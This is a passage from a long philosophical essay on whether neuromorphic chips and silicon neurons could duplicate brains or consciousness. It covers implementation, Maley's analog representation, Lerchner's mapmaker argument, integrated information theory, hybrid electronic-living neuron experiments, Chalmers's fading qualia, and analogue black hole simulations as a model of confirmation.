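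Another difficulty is that one device can implement several automata at once. For example, a gate's output might be high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middling otherwise. If we count only "high" as 1, it is an AND gate. If we count "middling" as 1 too, it is an OR gate. Both descriptions support all the right conditionals. Shagrir argues in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* that such cases undermine the view that implementing the right automaton is sufficient for a mind. Chalmers accepts multiple implementation and calls it a weak sense in which computational descriptions are observer-relative. We choose which description to use, but whether it is true of the device doesn't depend on us.

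### Maley on analog representation

The gate allows two readings because someone has to divide its voltages into bands, which an analog reading of a membrane doesn't require. *Analog Computation and Representation* (Maley, 2020) gives the most useful account of what an analog reading requires instead. Maley rejects the usual view that "analog" means continuous, because mid-20th-century analog computers contained components whose output jumped from one voltage to another.

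Maley defines a representation as analog if the amount of some physical property specifies the quantity it represents, and that amount consistently rises or consistently falls as the quantity rises. For example, the column in a thermometer gets taller as the temperature goes up. The definition includes a resolution, below which differences don't count, so a second hand that ticks is as analog as one that sweeps. By this definition, the current pulse in a BrainScaleS-2 synapse is analog even though it has only 64 possible heights.

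Maley's *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (2022) compares two ways of storing the number 86. An analog computer can use 86 volts, while a digital one can use the pattern 01010110, with 5 volts for each 1 and 0 volts for each 0. In the table, a number stored in this digital form is doubled, and so is the voltage on a silicon membrane with a capacitance of 2 picofarads and a leak conductance of 100 nanosiemens.

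| | Before | After doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Membrane voltage above rest | 0.1 V | 0.2 V |
| Extra charge on the membrane | 0.2 pC | 0.4 pC |
| Current through the leak | 10 nA | 20 nA |
| Stored number | 86 | 172 |
| Bit pattern | 01010110 | 10101100 |
| Elements at 5 volts | 4 | 4 |

When the analog circuit represents a higher membrane voltage, its membrane holds more charge and loses it faster. When a digital register stores a larger number, it can have the same number of elements at 5 volts, but in different places. A voltmeter can show which of two membrane states is larger, but not which of two bit patterns represents the larger number.

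"Twice the voltage" depends on where we put zero, and a user could measure from the chip's ground instead of from rest. But the resting voltage isn't an arbitrary choice of zero, because no current flows through the leak at that voltage and the circuit behaves differently on either side of it.

The contrast also weakens one of Searle's complaints, that a program has no causal powers beyond those of the hardware running it. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of a system: the task it performs, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the hardware. Maley (2021), in *The Physicality of Representation*, argues that analog computation has only two levels, because its representational level is not separate from the physical medium. In a silicon neuron, for example, the voltage that represents the membrane potential also trips the comparator.

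### Who decided what 450 millivolts means

Maley's definition specifies what makes a representation analog, but it doesn't explain why a voltage represents anything. Searle has a good reply here, because nothing in the capacitor makes one reading of its voltage the correct one. Suppose a user models a neuron that rests at −70 millivolts and fires at −50, and sets the chip to rest at 400 millivolts and fire at 600. Then 450 millivolts on the chip stands for −65 in the cell. Another user might set the chip to rest at 500 millivolts and fire at 600, so that 525 stands for −65. A third might use the first user's settings to model a leaky water tank.

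Spike addresses are arbitrary in a similar way. If a user swaps two neurons' addresses everywhere, in the router and in every synapse that stores them, the same neurons still excite one another, but swapping them only in the router changes the network. The address is therefore a label, while which circuit affects which is a physical fact about the chip in its current configuration. The user decides that a given circuit represents a cell in the fourth layer of a cat's cortex.

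Claims about a circuit's dynamics are separate from claims about what it computes or what its states mean. The dynamics of a silicon neuron don't depend on an observer. It follows the membrane equation to within its errors, and how someone interprets it doesn't affect when it fires. The voltages in a graphics processor simulating a neuron are equally real, but only the numbers they encode follow that equation.

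Whether the computation is observer-independent depends on the definition of computation. For Chalmers, computation is a matter of causal structure, which the analog circuit and the computer running the simulation both have regardless of what anyone thinks. Maley (2022) also requires that a mechanism manipulate representations and be sensitive only to the properties that do the representing, so painting a component red does not count as a computation. Analog chips meet the second condition only approximately. Heating BrainScaleS-2 to 90 °C, for example, changed the results of its multiplications. Maley argues that these criteria make computation an empirical matter rather than a matter of perspective, but concedes that researchers may disagree about what counts as a representation. If that depends on the observer, then so does computation under this definition.

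Of the three, meaning is the hardest to explain without an observer. When a chip in Heidelberg emulates a cat's neuron, only the experimenters connect the chip with the cat. The case is different when a signal guides behaviour, as in Maley's example of a moth whose ear produces more frequent spikes as a bat gets closer. The moth turns away at low spike rates and flies erratically at high ones. The rate tracks the bat's distance and guides the moth's flight without anyone reading it.

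The BrainScaleS-2 chip that turned an owl figure towards a sound did something comparable, since the position of the neuron that fired changed with the sound's direction. This fits Maley's definition of a discrete analog representation. The owl would go on turning towards sounds even if everyone forgot what the chip was for, so its signals have a better claim to meaning of their own than those of the cat's neuron on the bench. Someone could still say that the owl's signals get their meaning from the designers, because engineers chose the arrangement, whereas evolution produced the moth's.

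### Lerchner's mapmaker

Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind revived the argument about observers in March 2026 with *The Abstraction Fallacy*. Lerchner (2026) argues that symbolic computation is a description, not a process that occurs in nature by itself. Physics is continuous, so someone has to "alphabetize" it by dividing it into a finite set of meaningful states. Lerchner calls whoever does this the mapmaker and holds that only an agent that already has experiences can do it. If so, computation presupposes consciousness and can't produce it, so a program can simulate a conscious system's behaviour but can't instantiate its consciousness.

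Lerchner does not limit consciousness to living things, but he thinks that if an artificial system were ever conscious, it would be because of its physical constitution and never because of its program. His view is therefore more open to consciousness in silicon neurons than in numerical simulations, since designers of silicon neurons try to match the circuit's physical constitution to the equations.

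According to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious*, Lerchner's requirement for an alphabet applies to digital, analog and quantum computers alike. This makes sense if the requirement concerns what we call computation, because someone has to specify which of an analog circuit's states are relevant before we can say that it computes. But the membrane works without that specification. On this reading, Lerchner's argument rules out the idea that a silicon neuron might contribute to consciousness by computing the right thing. It neither supports nor counts against an explanation in terms of the neuron's voltages and currents.

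*The Structural Conditions of the Mapmaker* (2026) accepts Lerchner's whole argument and adds structural conditions that a mapmaker must satisfy. Alex Bogdan objects that Lerchner assumes that having real concepts requires consciousness, which risks settling the question by definition. Kanai and Ma's theory offers another way to answer Lerchner, because it counts only distinctions that affect how the system itself behaves.

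Spiking neurons are good evidence for this last reply. An input usually either sets off a full spike or fades away, so a continuous voltage produces two kinds of outcome, and the next cell responds to the difference. On the chip, a comparator does the same job. Although an engineer designed the comparator, nobody designed the neuron's sodium channels, so continuous physics can produce discrete states without an experiencing agent. Lerchner could answer that a spike is not yet a symbol, because a symbol has to mean something. That answer is reasonable, but it moves the argument from computation to meaning, which Chalmers's account of computation doesn't require.

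### Hardware with fixed roles

Derek Shiller of the research organisation Rethink Priorities proposes that it may matter how a system's hardware divides up the work. *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment* (Shiller, 2026) calls a system "enbrained" to the degree that specific pieces of hardware play the main parts of its algorithm. These pieces must keep roughly the same roles from moment to moment and serve only that system over its life. A chip built solely for the calculations in Bitcoin mining enbrains them. The hardware behind the website RANDOM.ORG always does the same job, but for many unrelated systems, so it doesn't meet the last requirement.

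Requiring enbrainment, meaning that each part of an algorithm has its own lasting physical part, could help answer Putnam, because no one could then assemble the implementation afterwards from scattered states of a rock. Chalmers's demand for separate regions imposes a similar constraint. Shiller argues that brains are fairly enbrained and ordinary computers are not. In a computer, the same processor runs many programs in turn, and a stored variable can move between memory locations while the program runs.

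This distinction doesn't match the one between analog and digital hardware. Shiller's main examples of neuromorphic hardware include Loihi and SpiNNaker, which are digital, but their processors largely keep the same roles over time. Among analog systems, BrainScaleS-2 is more enbrained than Neurogrid, whose synapses share circuits.

Research chips don't easily meet the requirement of dedication over a system's life. Heidelberg's platform runs thousands of experiments a day, so the same circuit might be part of a cortex model in the morning and steer a virtual bee in the afternoon. If consciousness required such dedication, whether a network had experiences now could depend partly on what the next user loaded. That seems a good reason to drop the requirement, at least for consciousness. Shiller claims only that enbrainment may matter and comes in degrees.

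### Integrated information theory

In integrated information theory, consciousness depends only on physical causes and effects, so the dispute over symbols does not arise. The theory uses a measure called Φ, which is roughly how much a system's cause-and-effect structure changes when we cut the system at its weakest link. If the cut makes no difference, Φ is zero and the system as a whole has no experience. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, describe this structure as intrinsic to the system, as mass is to a body.

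Whether a computer is conscious therefore doesn't depend on whether its program describes a brain. Tononi and Koch compare simulating a brain to simulating a giant star, which doesn't bend space-time around the computer. To find out whether the computer is conscious, we would have to analyse its transistors. Tononi and Koch suspect that these would form many tiny systems with low Φ, because each digital component receives input from few others and sends output to few. Findlay and colleagues (2024), cited by Kanai and Ma, later argued from the theory that a stored-program computer can match another system's function perfectly without matching its consciousness.

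In a note, Tononi and Koch allow that a neuromorphic model of the brain, built directly in hardware rather than in software on a digital computer, might one day approximate our level of consciousness. This is the clearest support from any major theory for the idea that emulation could produce consciousness where simulation fails. Their point doesn't cover every system called neuromorphic, since Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker run programs.

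Even BrainScaleS-2 is a doubtful case. Its neurons have many inputs, as the theory seems to favour, but the spikes between them pass through shared digital routers. Tononi and Koch expect the kind of components in these routers to break a system into small pieces. Under the theory, the routers would have to count as part of the physical system, whatever the equivalent connections in a brain look like. Tononi and Koch acknowledge that nobody can calculate Φ precisely for a realistic system, and they treat conclusions about machines as extrapolations from a theory that needs testing on people first.

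## Artificial neurons wired to living ones, and the argument from gradual replacement

A total artificial heart can be called a duplicate largely because it keeps a patient's blood moving after surgeons have removed the real one. A similar test for an artificial neuron is to connect it in place of a living cell in a network and see whether the network still works. Researchers have done this with single cells in crustaceans. Philosophers have imagined replacing every neuron in a human brain, one at a time, and have asked what would happen to the person's experience.

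### One cell in a lobster

In the California spiny lobster, a group of 14 neurons called the pyloric circuit controls the muscles that move shredded food out of the stomach. Its neurons fire in rhythmic bursts. A team at the University of California, San Diego, found that three or four variables were usually enough to describe the voltage of an isolated cell, and built an analog circuit that obeys three equations. Pinto, Varona and colleagues (2000), in *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons*, give a later version. With the constants rounded and an extra, slower equation left out, it reads

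dx/dt = y + 3x² − x³ − z + 3

dy/dt = 1 − 5x² − y

dz/dt = 0.002 (4(x + 1.6) − z)

Here x is the membrane potential in arbitrary units, y a fast current and z a slow one. During a burst, z rises slowly and pulls x down until the burst ends. Then z falls and the next burst begins. The polynomials describe the cell's overall behaviour and don't represent individual ion channels. According to UCSD (1999), the parts cost $7.50.

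*Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms* (Szücs, Varona and colleagues, 2000) reported the replacement experiment, in which an electronic neuron stood in for the AB neuron, a cell that bursts without any input and belongs to the living network's pacemaker group. Abarbanel and Selverston (2000), in *Physics and Medicine*, recount that the remaining living neurons oscillated too irregularly for muscles to use their signals. When the team connected the electronic neuron so that current flowed between it and the living cells, the natural rhythm returned.

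UCSD's press release describes the electronic neuron as a member of the full group of 14, but Pinto and colleagues say it interacted with an isolated pair of cells, called PD neurons. The more modest description is probably accurate. In either case, the team restored a pattern of voltages. Abarbanel and Selverston do not report that any muscle contracted or any food moved.

In a follow-up, Pinto and colleagues coupled a four-equation neuron to one living PD cell. They used one glass electrode to measure the cell's voltage and another to inject current proportional to the difference between the two neurons' voltages. With positive coupling, the two burst together, but their individual spikes did not line up. With strong negative coupling, which doesn't occur in nature, they burst alternately. Pairs of living cells had behaved in much the same way.

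The AB neuron was a good choice for replacement because it connects to the PD neurons through electrical synapses, which pass current directly from cell to cell, as wires and electrodes can. In the follow-up, Pinto and colleagues used a drug to block the chemical synapses from the rest of the circuit. They also reshaped the electronic neuron's output until its amplitude and the relative size of its spikes matched the living cell's. *Automatic calibration for hybrid circuits of living and artificial neurons* (Reyes-Sánchez, Elices and colleagues, 2017) explains that most such experiments need similar rescaling. Doing it by hand is slow and can damage the cells, which survive only a short time in the dish.

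Numerically simulated neurons can pass the same test. In *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons* (1992), Renaud-Le Masson, Le Masson and colleagues connected model neurons running on a digital signal processor to a living network in real time. Pinto and colleagues report that this digital neuron replaced several kinds of pyloric cell and reproduced many aspects of the rhythm. Pinto's group preferred analog circuits because they were cheap, fast and easy to connect to a cell without converters. Replacement therefore tests whether an artificial neuron delivers the right current at the right time, which a numerical simulation connected through suitable electrodes can also do.

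### Neurons fitted to recorded cells

A medical implant may need to respond as a particular cell would to any input, which is harder than restoring a rhythm. In *Optimal solid state neurons* (2019), Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues designed subthreshold circuits for this purpose, with up to six ion channels. They recorded from neurons in slices of rat brain, some from the hippocampus and others from a region that controls breathing. Each cell received 60 different currents, which mixed sudden steps with chaotic fluctuations. A program then searched for the settings at which the chip's equations best followed just under a second of the recording. The team fixed those settings and ran the equations forward to predict the rest.

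The predicted voltages matched the recorded ones by 94 to 97%, but the spike times matched much less closely. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect, the published examples score 29% and 43% for the hippocampal neuron and 56% and 71% for the respiratory one.

The voltage score is high partly because a model can miss every spike and still score well. The score is 100% minus the root-mean-square error, expressed as a percentage of the full voltage range, which is 145 millivolts in the cell. Suppose a neuron fires ten spikes a second, each 100 millivolts high and 1 millisecond long, and a model matches its voltage except that it never fires. The model is off by 100 millivolts for 1% of the time, so its root-mean-square error is 10 millivolts and its score is 93%. Some of the disagreement in spike times may come from the cells, because random fluctuations shift a living neuron's spikes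 from one trial to the next.

Abu-Hassan and colleagues made their predictions for the rat cells by numerically integrating the chip's equations. They compared the hardware with its equations in a simpler, three-channel version, and the two agreed closely apart from small timing differences. They did not wire a chip to living tissue. They also blocked the cells' synapses with drugs and injected current directly into the cell body, so they didn't test how an artificial neuron would handle chemical input or signals arriving along dendrites. The respiratory neuron consumed 139 nanowatts at 240 spikes a second, which would suit an implant.

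Several other devices drive living tissue without replacing a particular cell. *Generation of Locomotor-Like Activity in the Isolated Rat Spinal Cord* (2016) describes a digital pattern generator that stimulated two sites in a newborn rat's spinal cord, kept alive in a dish, and produced the left-right alternation typical of walking. The review *Artificial Nervous Systems* (2025) describes an artificial nerve that turned pressure on a sensor into movements of a cockroach's leg, with more pressure producing a larger swing. Another system in the review connected sensors to the brain and sciatic nerve of rats. These experiments show that artificial circuits can send useful signals to nerves and muscles, but a device can do that without duplicating living tissue, as a pacemaker does in the heart.

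### Fading qualia

Even a perfect replacement in a lobster would not reveal whether artificial neurons preserve experience. In 1995 David Chalmers tried to settle that question with a thought experiment about fading qualia. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. The argument begins by assuming the opposite of what Chalmers wants to show:

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of a conscious person's brain has the same organisation, meaning the same pattern of causes and effects among its neurons, but no experience.
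2. Imagine a series of cases between the person and the copy. In each, a chip replaces one more neuron and responds to every input exactly as that neuron did.
3. Behaviour stays the same throughout, because every chip passes on the same signals as the cell it replaced.
4. Experience must disappear somewhere in the series. If it vanished all at once, a single neuron among billions would make the difference between full experience and none. Chalmers considers this implausible.
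5. If it faded gradually, someone in the middle of the series would have dim experiences. Looking at a bright red shirt, this person might see only a faint pink, yet would say and sincerely judge that the shirt looked bright red.
6. This person would be rational and attentive but wrong about almost everything they experienced. Chalmers considers this implausible too.
7. So experience probably doesn't disappear, and the silicon copy is conscious.

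Chalmers accepts that fading is logically possible. His claim is that it is very unlikely given the laws of nature in our world.

John Searle had already described such a case in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). Surgeons gradually replace a patient's brain with chips. The patient realises that he is going blind and wants to say so, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. His experience shrinks to nothing while his behaviour continues as before. Searle also allowed that experience might survive unchanged, or survive while the patient lost control of his body. He meant the example to show that behaviour and experience can each occur without the other.

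The patient's alarm is a problem for Searle. The original brain would not have produced the thought "I'm going blind" at that moment, and the partly replaced brain has the same organisation, so the thought would have to occur without any corresponding change in how the neurons and chips affect one another. Searle could instead say that the patient doesn't notice the loss, but Chalmers finds this implausible in step 6. Some patients with brain damage do fail to notice that they are blind and insist that they can see, but their damage disrupts how the brain processes information, which Chalmers's replacement would not do.

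Chalmers has the stronger argument in this exchange, but it rests on an intuition about a case nobody has encountered. The person's reports could not confirm that intuition, because the chips guarantee the same reports whether or not experience fades. Integrated information theory also implies that whether experience fades could depend on the replacement hardware's internal workings, even if behaviour stays the same.

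If Chalmers is right, whether the replacement neurons are physical emulations or numerical simulations makes no difference to experience. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* describes his replacement parts as digital chips. They need only the right inputs and outputs, so a chip that calculates the membrane potential would work as well as one that physically produces that voltage.

### Chemical signals

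Step 2 assumes that a chip can respond to every input as a neuron does. Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, doubts this. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* quotes her 2024 remark that a perfect input-output equivalent of a neuron would have to be "something more like a duplicate".

Chirimuuta's main reason is chemistry. A spike releases transmitter at a synapse, and the transmitter works by binding to particular proteins in the receiving cell. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, Chirimuuta (2026) draws on work by Rosa Cao to argue that every neuron carries a set of chemical sensors. Many of the relevant signals also involve glia, brain cells that do not fire spikes. An artificial neuron would have to detect and release the same molecules as the cell it replaced. Chirimuuta sees no efficient way to do this without reproducing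 the original chemistry, and a device that did so would be close to being a living cell.

For example, Pinto and colleagues mention an experiment on the lobster circuit in which Rob Elson used neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how neurons respond, to change the strength of the inhibition between two living cells. An electronic neuron in the same circuit has no receptors for these chemicals, so an experimenter would have to notice the change and adjust the electronic synapse by hand. The partly living synapse described earlier does respond to dopamine, but the dopamine comes from living cells.

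Chalmers's series is a thought experiment, so it can use any replacement device that the laws of nature permit, including a chip with chemical sensors and tiny stores of transmitter. Chemical signalling makes such a device hard to build, but not necessarily impossible. If only a living cell could replace a neuron, the series would show only that experience survives when one living cell replaces another, which few people doubt.

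### Practical medium dependence

Chirimuuta's 2026 paper therefore asks what is feasible. She calls a system's functions practically medium independent if two conditions hold:

1. Some formal description of the system can feasibly run in a fundamentally different material, with resources that humans could realistically obtain.
2. The same description is rich enough to account for all the functions that scientists have observed in the system.

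She considers only the brain's cognitive functions. Current artificial neural networks meet the first condition but leave out too much of what brain tissue does to meet the second. A description of every relevant molecule might meet the second, but simulating it for even one neural circuit would take too much computing power. If no description meets both conditions, the brain is practically medium dependent.

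Her argument that this is probably the case starts from energy. Suppose someone signals with one arm. Each position conveys one bit if only "up" and "down" count, but four bits if an observer can tell 16 angles apart. The four-bit code is harder to transfer to something that doesn't bend, such as a lamp with an on-off switch. In general, a signalling system saves resources by using more of its material's particular properties, which ties it more closely to that material.

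A digital computer does the reverse. It uses only two voltage levels and spends energy to keep other properties, such as temperature, from interfering. There was no selection pressure to make brains portable in this way, but there was strong pressure to save energy. The human brain runs on about 17 watts, which is already around a fifth of the body's resting energy use. Chirimuuta concludes that brains probably evolved to use many properties of living cells for signalling, including chemical pathways that cells already used for metabolism.

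Chirimuuta describes how Zoe Drayson and Gualtiero Piccinini defend medium independence. Drayson grants that the physical properties of neural tissue affect how it processes information. But she holds that computing means implementing a formal system, which never requires a particular material, so computation is as medium independent in a brain as in electronics. Piccinini contrasts computing with catching mice. Mousetraps can have many designs, but they must all act physically on a mouse, whereas a system that computes doesn't have to produce any particular physical effect. He counts spikes as medium independent and cites the success of artificial networks as models of the visual system.

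Chirimuuta replies that a model which leaves out details does not show that the brain implements a formal system, and that even if the brain does implement one, an equivalent machine might need a data centre the size of a continent. The point about size doesn't contradict Drayson, whose claim is about what computation is, not what anyone could build. For the same reason, it doesn't refute Chalmers's argument, but it makes the argument less relevant to any chip engineers are likely to produce.

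The energy argument plausibly explains why brains are hard to copy, but it doesn't establish how much chemistry a copy needs. Silicon also has useful properties, and analog designers exploit them for the same reason that evolution exploited those of cells. A different material might achieve the same function efficiently by different means. Chirimuuta also acknowledges that nobody has calculated how much energy it would take to simulate the chemistry of a neural circuit, and that analog machines might need less than digital ones. She cites a very simplified model of visual cortex that performed surprisingly well compared with a detailed one. The lobster experiment also suggests that a simple model can be enough, since three variables restored a rhythm, but a rhythm is only one function and her second condition requires all of them.

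### A twin that grows up with its host

Benitez, Pennartz and Senn (2023), in *The conductor model of consciousness, our neuromorphic twins, and the human-AI deal*, give a version of the replacement argument that doesn't begin by replacing single neurons. They respond to the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, who objects that if chips differ radically from neurons, a chip can't faithfully replace even the first neuron.

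Benitez and colleagues imagine a baby whose degenerating cortex makes it hard for the child to move and speak. Doctors implant a soft neuromorphic chip that receives signals from the child's limbs and speech muscles, as well as from smart glasses and earpieces, and helps to control the muscles. The chip includes a language model adapted to the child, and its synapses learn as the child grows. A blood sugar sensor adjusts the chip's energy supply. In time, the chip also learns to predict and represent the child's feelings. Engineers then combine what many such implants have learned into a complete artificial brain and put it in a robot. Benitez and colleagues argue that if every piece of this brain can contribute to a patient's conscious experience, there is no reason the whole could not be conscious.

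Learning helps against Fuchs's objection because the implant and the brain around it can adapt to each other, so the implant doesn't have to match any particular cell. But the new version gives up the unchanging organisation that made Chalmers's argument strong. Because the organisation stays the same throughout his series, a rational person whose experience faded would be mistaken about it. The robot's brain combines material from many patients, and no single person's organisation stays intact throughout.

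A device can also contribute to someone's experience without being able to experience anything itself, as a hearing aid does. The patient's remaining living brain might have all the experience, with the implant only sending it signals. Benitez and colleagues accept that an outside observer can't tell whether an artificial brain with all the right functions also feels anything. They expect flexible, carbon-based hardware to come much closer to biological neurons. However, the implant they describe monitors blood sugar for the device as a whole, and Chirimuuta's objection is about the many chemical sensors in each neuron.

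## What a physical model can confirm about its target

Wiring an artificial neuron to living cells shows directly whether the two behave alike. But most silicon neurons are never connected to living tissue, and their users want to draw conclusions about the cortex from the spike patterns of a network on a chip. Physicists and philosophers have argued for years over a similar inference, from fluids in a laboratory to black holes. They call this analogue simulation, which means learning about an inaccessible system by experimenting on a different one that obeys the same equations.

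### Sonic black holes

In 1974 the physicist Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should emit faint thermal radiation. Nobody has detected it. A black hole as heavy as the sun would have a temperature of about 60 billionths of a kelvin, far below the 2.7 kelvin of the microwave radiation that fills space. The calculation also has a weak point, called the trans-Planckian problem. Gravity stretches any wave that escapes from close to the horizon, the boundary inside which light can't escape. If we follow these waves back in time, their wavelengths become so short that the theories Hawking used should no longer apply.

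Unruh (1981), in *Experimental Black-Hole Evaporation?*, described a fluid with the same problem. The fluid flows inwards, faster and faster, until it exceeds the speed of sound. Sound from beyond that point can't travel back upstream, so the point acts as a horizon for sound. Unruh showed that sound waves in such a flow obey the same equations as a simple field near a black hole. Hawking's reasoning then predicts thermal sound from the horizon, at a temperature of

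T = (ħ/2πk) dv/dr

Here dv/dr is how steeply the flow speed changes at the horizon, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and k is Boltzmann's constant. For a horizon 1 millimetre in radius and a sound speed of 300 metres a second, Unruh calculated a temperature of about 0.3 millionths of a kelvin. The fluid equations fail at the distance between atoms, much as the equations for smooth space and time should fail at about 10⁻³³ centimetres. But physicists understand atoms, so they can find out whether this failure affects the fluid's radiation.

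Steinhauer (2015), in *Observation of quantum Hawking radiation and its entanglement*, reported Hawking radiation in a Bose-Einstein condensate, a cloud of atoms so cold that they share one quantum state. A laser created a sharp step in the cloud's potential energy and swept it along the cloud. Relative to the step, the atoms flowed at 0.24 millimetres a second outside the horizon, slower than the local speed of sound (0.57), and at 1.02 inside it, faster than sound (0.25). In theory, the horizon produces sound particles in pairs, one of which escapes while its partner falls in. In 4,600 runs over six days, Steinhauer found matching density fluctuations at points that such partners would reach at the same time. Assuming that excitations of different frequencies are uncorrelated, the high-energy pairs were also entangled, meaning correlated in a way that only quantum physics allows.

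Ulf Leonhardt disputed Steinhauer's result in *Questioning the recent observation of quantum Hawking radiation* (2016). Steinhauer defended it in *Response to version 2 of the note* (2016), putting the entanglement at 5.7 standard deviations, and his group then published *Observation of thermal Hawking radiation at the Hawking temperature* (2018). In Physics Today's *Experimental black hole evaporation*, Unruh called for someone to repeat and improve the condensate experiments. Experiments with light are further behind. According to *Analogue Hawking radiation in nonlinear quantum optics* (2026), nearly all of them still study waves that the experimenters send in rather than radiation that arises spontaneously. The philosophers mostly grant Steinhauer's result and ask what it would tell us about black holes.

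### The argument from universality

Dardashti, Thebault and Winsberg (2014), in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation*, argue that such experiments could confirm that real black holes radiate. In simplified form, their argument runs:

1. Under certain conditions, the fluid model describes the fluid accurately.
2. Under certain conditions, Hawking's model describes black holes accurately.
3. The two models have the same mathematical form.
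4. Nobody can observe a black hole closely enough to look for the radiation.
5. Experiments show the effect in the fluid, so black holes should show its counterpart.

They don't think that shared equations are enough. They also want grounds from outside both models for believing that the effect doesn't depend on microscopic detail. Physicists call this independence universality. One ground is a calculation, published by Unruh and Ralf Schützhold in 2005, showing that the radiation appears whatever happens at very short wavelengths, as long as the waves meet certain conditions. For example, the waves must start in their lowest-energy state, and their surroundings must change slowly enough for them to stay in it. The other would be experiments that find the effect in very different materials.

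A physical model can be more informative when its material is messy. *Measurement of stimulated Hawking emission in an analogue system* (2010) describes a search for this emission in a water tank with turbulence and viscosity, which Hawking's idealised calculation leaves out. An effect that still appears under these conditions is less likely to depend on the details of one system.

Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, restate the argument in terms of probabilities. They use four statements:

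- X: physics at very short wavelengths makes no significant difference to the radiation, in fluids or in black holes.
- A: the fluid model is accurate.
- M: Hawking's model of black holes is accurate.
- E: experimenters observe the effect in the fluid.

If X is true, both A and M are more likely. Observing E raises the probability of A, which raises that of X, which raises that of M. Without X, fluids and black holes are not connected, so E does not change the probability of M, even though the equations match.

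Suppose a physicist gives X a probability of 60%, and thinks that M is 90% likely if X is true and 10% likely if it is false. The initial probability of M is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%. Suppose also that success in each new material is 1.9 times as likely if X is true as if it is false. Dardashti and colleagues use this ratio in one of their examples, with the same gap of 80 percentage points between the two conditional probabilities of M.

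| Materials that show the effect | Probability of X | Probability of M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 58% |
| 1 | 74% | 69% |
| 2 | 84% | 78% |
| 4 | 95% | 86% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90% |

The last row shows the highest confidence about black holes that the physicist can reach through experiments on fluids. Those experiments can remove the doubt about X, but a 10% doubt about black holes would remain even if X were certain.

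### The charge of circularity

In *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018) object to step 2. Nobody knows whether Hawking's model describes real black holes, and physicists wanted to detect the radiation partly to find out. In their view, the fluid experiments can confirm that anything that obeys the model will radiate, but they provide no evidence about whether black holes obey it. They add that Unruh and Schützhold's calculation relies on a preferred frame of reference at very short wavelengths, which conventional experiments have made unlikely.

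They think the Bayesian version has the same fault, because it assumes that X bears on M. They object that, with enough laboratory work, we could become ever more certain about black holes without observing one.

The objection succeeds against the original argument, which takes step 2 for granted, but it is weaker against the Bayesian version. The trans-Planckian problem is a major reason to doubt Hawking's model, so solving it should make the model somewhat more credible. That gain has a limit. A sceptic who thinks M is 20% likely if X is true, and 5% likely otherwise, will never be more than 20% confident in M, however many fluids are shown to radiate. The experiments can settle one of several doubts about the model, which is weaker support than "confirmation" usually suggests.

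Crowther and colleagues also give an example about consciousness. A functionalist thinks it 75% likely that any system with a certain functional organisation is conscious, and a dualist thinks it 1% likely. Both observe thousands of conscious humans. If each observation raised both probabilities, the dualist would eventually have to accept that the population of China, suitably organised, is conscious too. This seems absurd, because observing humans doesn't address whether that functional organisation is enough for consciousness in other systems.

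But the Bayesian version doesn't have this consequence. The dualist also expects humans to be conscious, so the observations are equally likely whether or not functional organisation is what matters. The ratio, which was 1.9 in the table, is 1 here, so neither probability should change. A match between two systems is evidence only to the extent that it would have been less likely if their shared feature were irrelevant.

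### Later responses

According to *Annotated bibliography* (2023), the philosopher Grace Field stresses that universality arguments need empirical support before analogue experiments can confirm anything. She also suggests other uses for the experiments, such as studying the fluids for their own sake and testing how robust a predicted effect is.

Nappo and Cangiotti (2025), in *What's so special about black hole simulations?*, criticise both sides. They point out, against Dardashti and colleagues, that Unruh and Schützhold's result is conditional. Nobody knows whether its conditions hold for black holes, and Unruh and Schützhold themselves describe exceptions that look physically reasonable. Adding more fluids therefore enlarges a class that may not include black holes.

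One reply to Crowther and colleagues is that their charge of circularity would rule out too much good science. In 1610 Galileo inferred that the Moon has mountains, because the edge of the shadow on its surface was wavy, like the edge of sunlight on mountains at dawn. He had no independent proof that light behaves the same way on the Moon as on Earth, yet his observation surely supported his conclusion.

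Nappo and Cangiotti prefer an older account of analogy by the philosopher Mary Hesse. On this account, an analogy supports a prediction if scientists can recognise the similarities without relying on the prediction, the similarities are relevant to it, and no known difference undermines it. They think sonic horizons meet these conditions and give Hawking's prediction limited support.

Galileo, though, saw the wavy line on the Moon itself, whereas physicists have no evidence of Hawking radiation from any black hole. An earlier version of Nappo and Cangiotti's *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022) acknowledges that Galileo reasoned from an effect to its cause, while the black hole argument goes from cause to effect. It compares the latter to predicting a drug's effect on people from its effect on mice. But pharmacologists have tried many drugs on both, so they know roughly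 how often results in mice fail to hold in people. Physicists have no such record for fluids and black holes. Experiments on fluids probably lend some support to the claim about black holes, but it is hard to say how much.

### Whether shared material helps

A fluid has little in common physically with the black hole it models, but a silicon neuron and a living one both have a voltage across a capacitance. Some philosophers think sharing material with the target makes an experiment more informative than a simulation. Francesco Guala argued in 2002 that the same material causes operate in an experiment and its target, while a simulation resembles its target only in form. Mary Morgan argued in 2005 that experiments can confound scientists as well as surprise them. A model can surprise its builder with an unforeseen consequence of its assumptions, but an experiment can produce a result that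 those assumptions don't allow.

Parker (2009), in *Does matter really matter?*, argues that a computer simulation study is a material experiment performed on a computer. Parker holds that similarity in the respects relevant to the question justifies an inference, and that shared material doesn't guarantee this similarity. A tank of real air and water is made of the same stuff as the atmosphere, but a numerical model is a better guide to tomorrow's weather. *Computer simulations as experiments* (2008) also argues that running on physical machines isn't what makes simulations informative. *Computer Simulations and Traditional Experimentation* argues that Guala's idea of an experiment is too narrow, and distinguishes analog simulations from digital ones, as Trenholme does.

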